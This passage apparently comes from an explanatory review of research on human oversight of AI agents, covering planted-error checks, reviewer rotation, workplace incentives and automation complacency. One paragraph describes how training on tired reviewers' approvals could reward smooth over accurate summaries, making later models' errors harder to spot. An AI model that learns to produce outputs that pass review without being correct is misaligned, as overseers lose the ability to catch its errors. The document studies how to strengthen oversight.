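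Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss several planted errors should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend longer on more complicated work and ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people are judged by it. Reviewers whose pay depends on catching planted errors will learn what planted errors look like. Reporting results by team instead of by person would reduce that pressure but hide who needs help.

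Rotation could mean moving people between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same job, or having them regularly do the work without AI. Unaided work may not be enough, because Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned little from answering first without feedback. The sampled answer-first checks could also serve as this practice if people were later told the correct answers.

Critics could object that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often many in a row. Neither side has long-term data on overseers. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the objection that better explanations and logs would be enough, arguing that these are necessary but do nothing about tiredness or a reviewer's lack of expertise to judge the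 work.

They also describe how weak oversight could make later AI systems worse. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate models. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth summaries over accurate ones, and the next model's errors will be harder to spot. This is a prediction, but Shi and colleagues' results make it plausible, because people with AI help approved more of what the models got wrong. Training only on judgements people made before seeing the AI's help would remove one source of the problem.

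Several of their proposals concern the job rather than the interface. The person who approves an output should not benefit from its approval, and employers should drop targets that reward volume. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, a required test or a sampled check would have taken time away from meeting that target.
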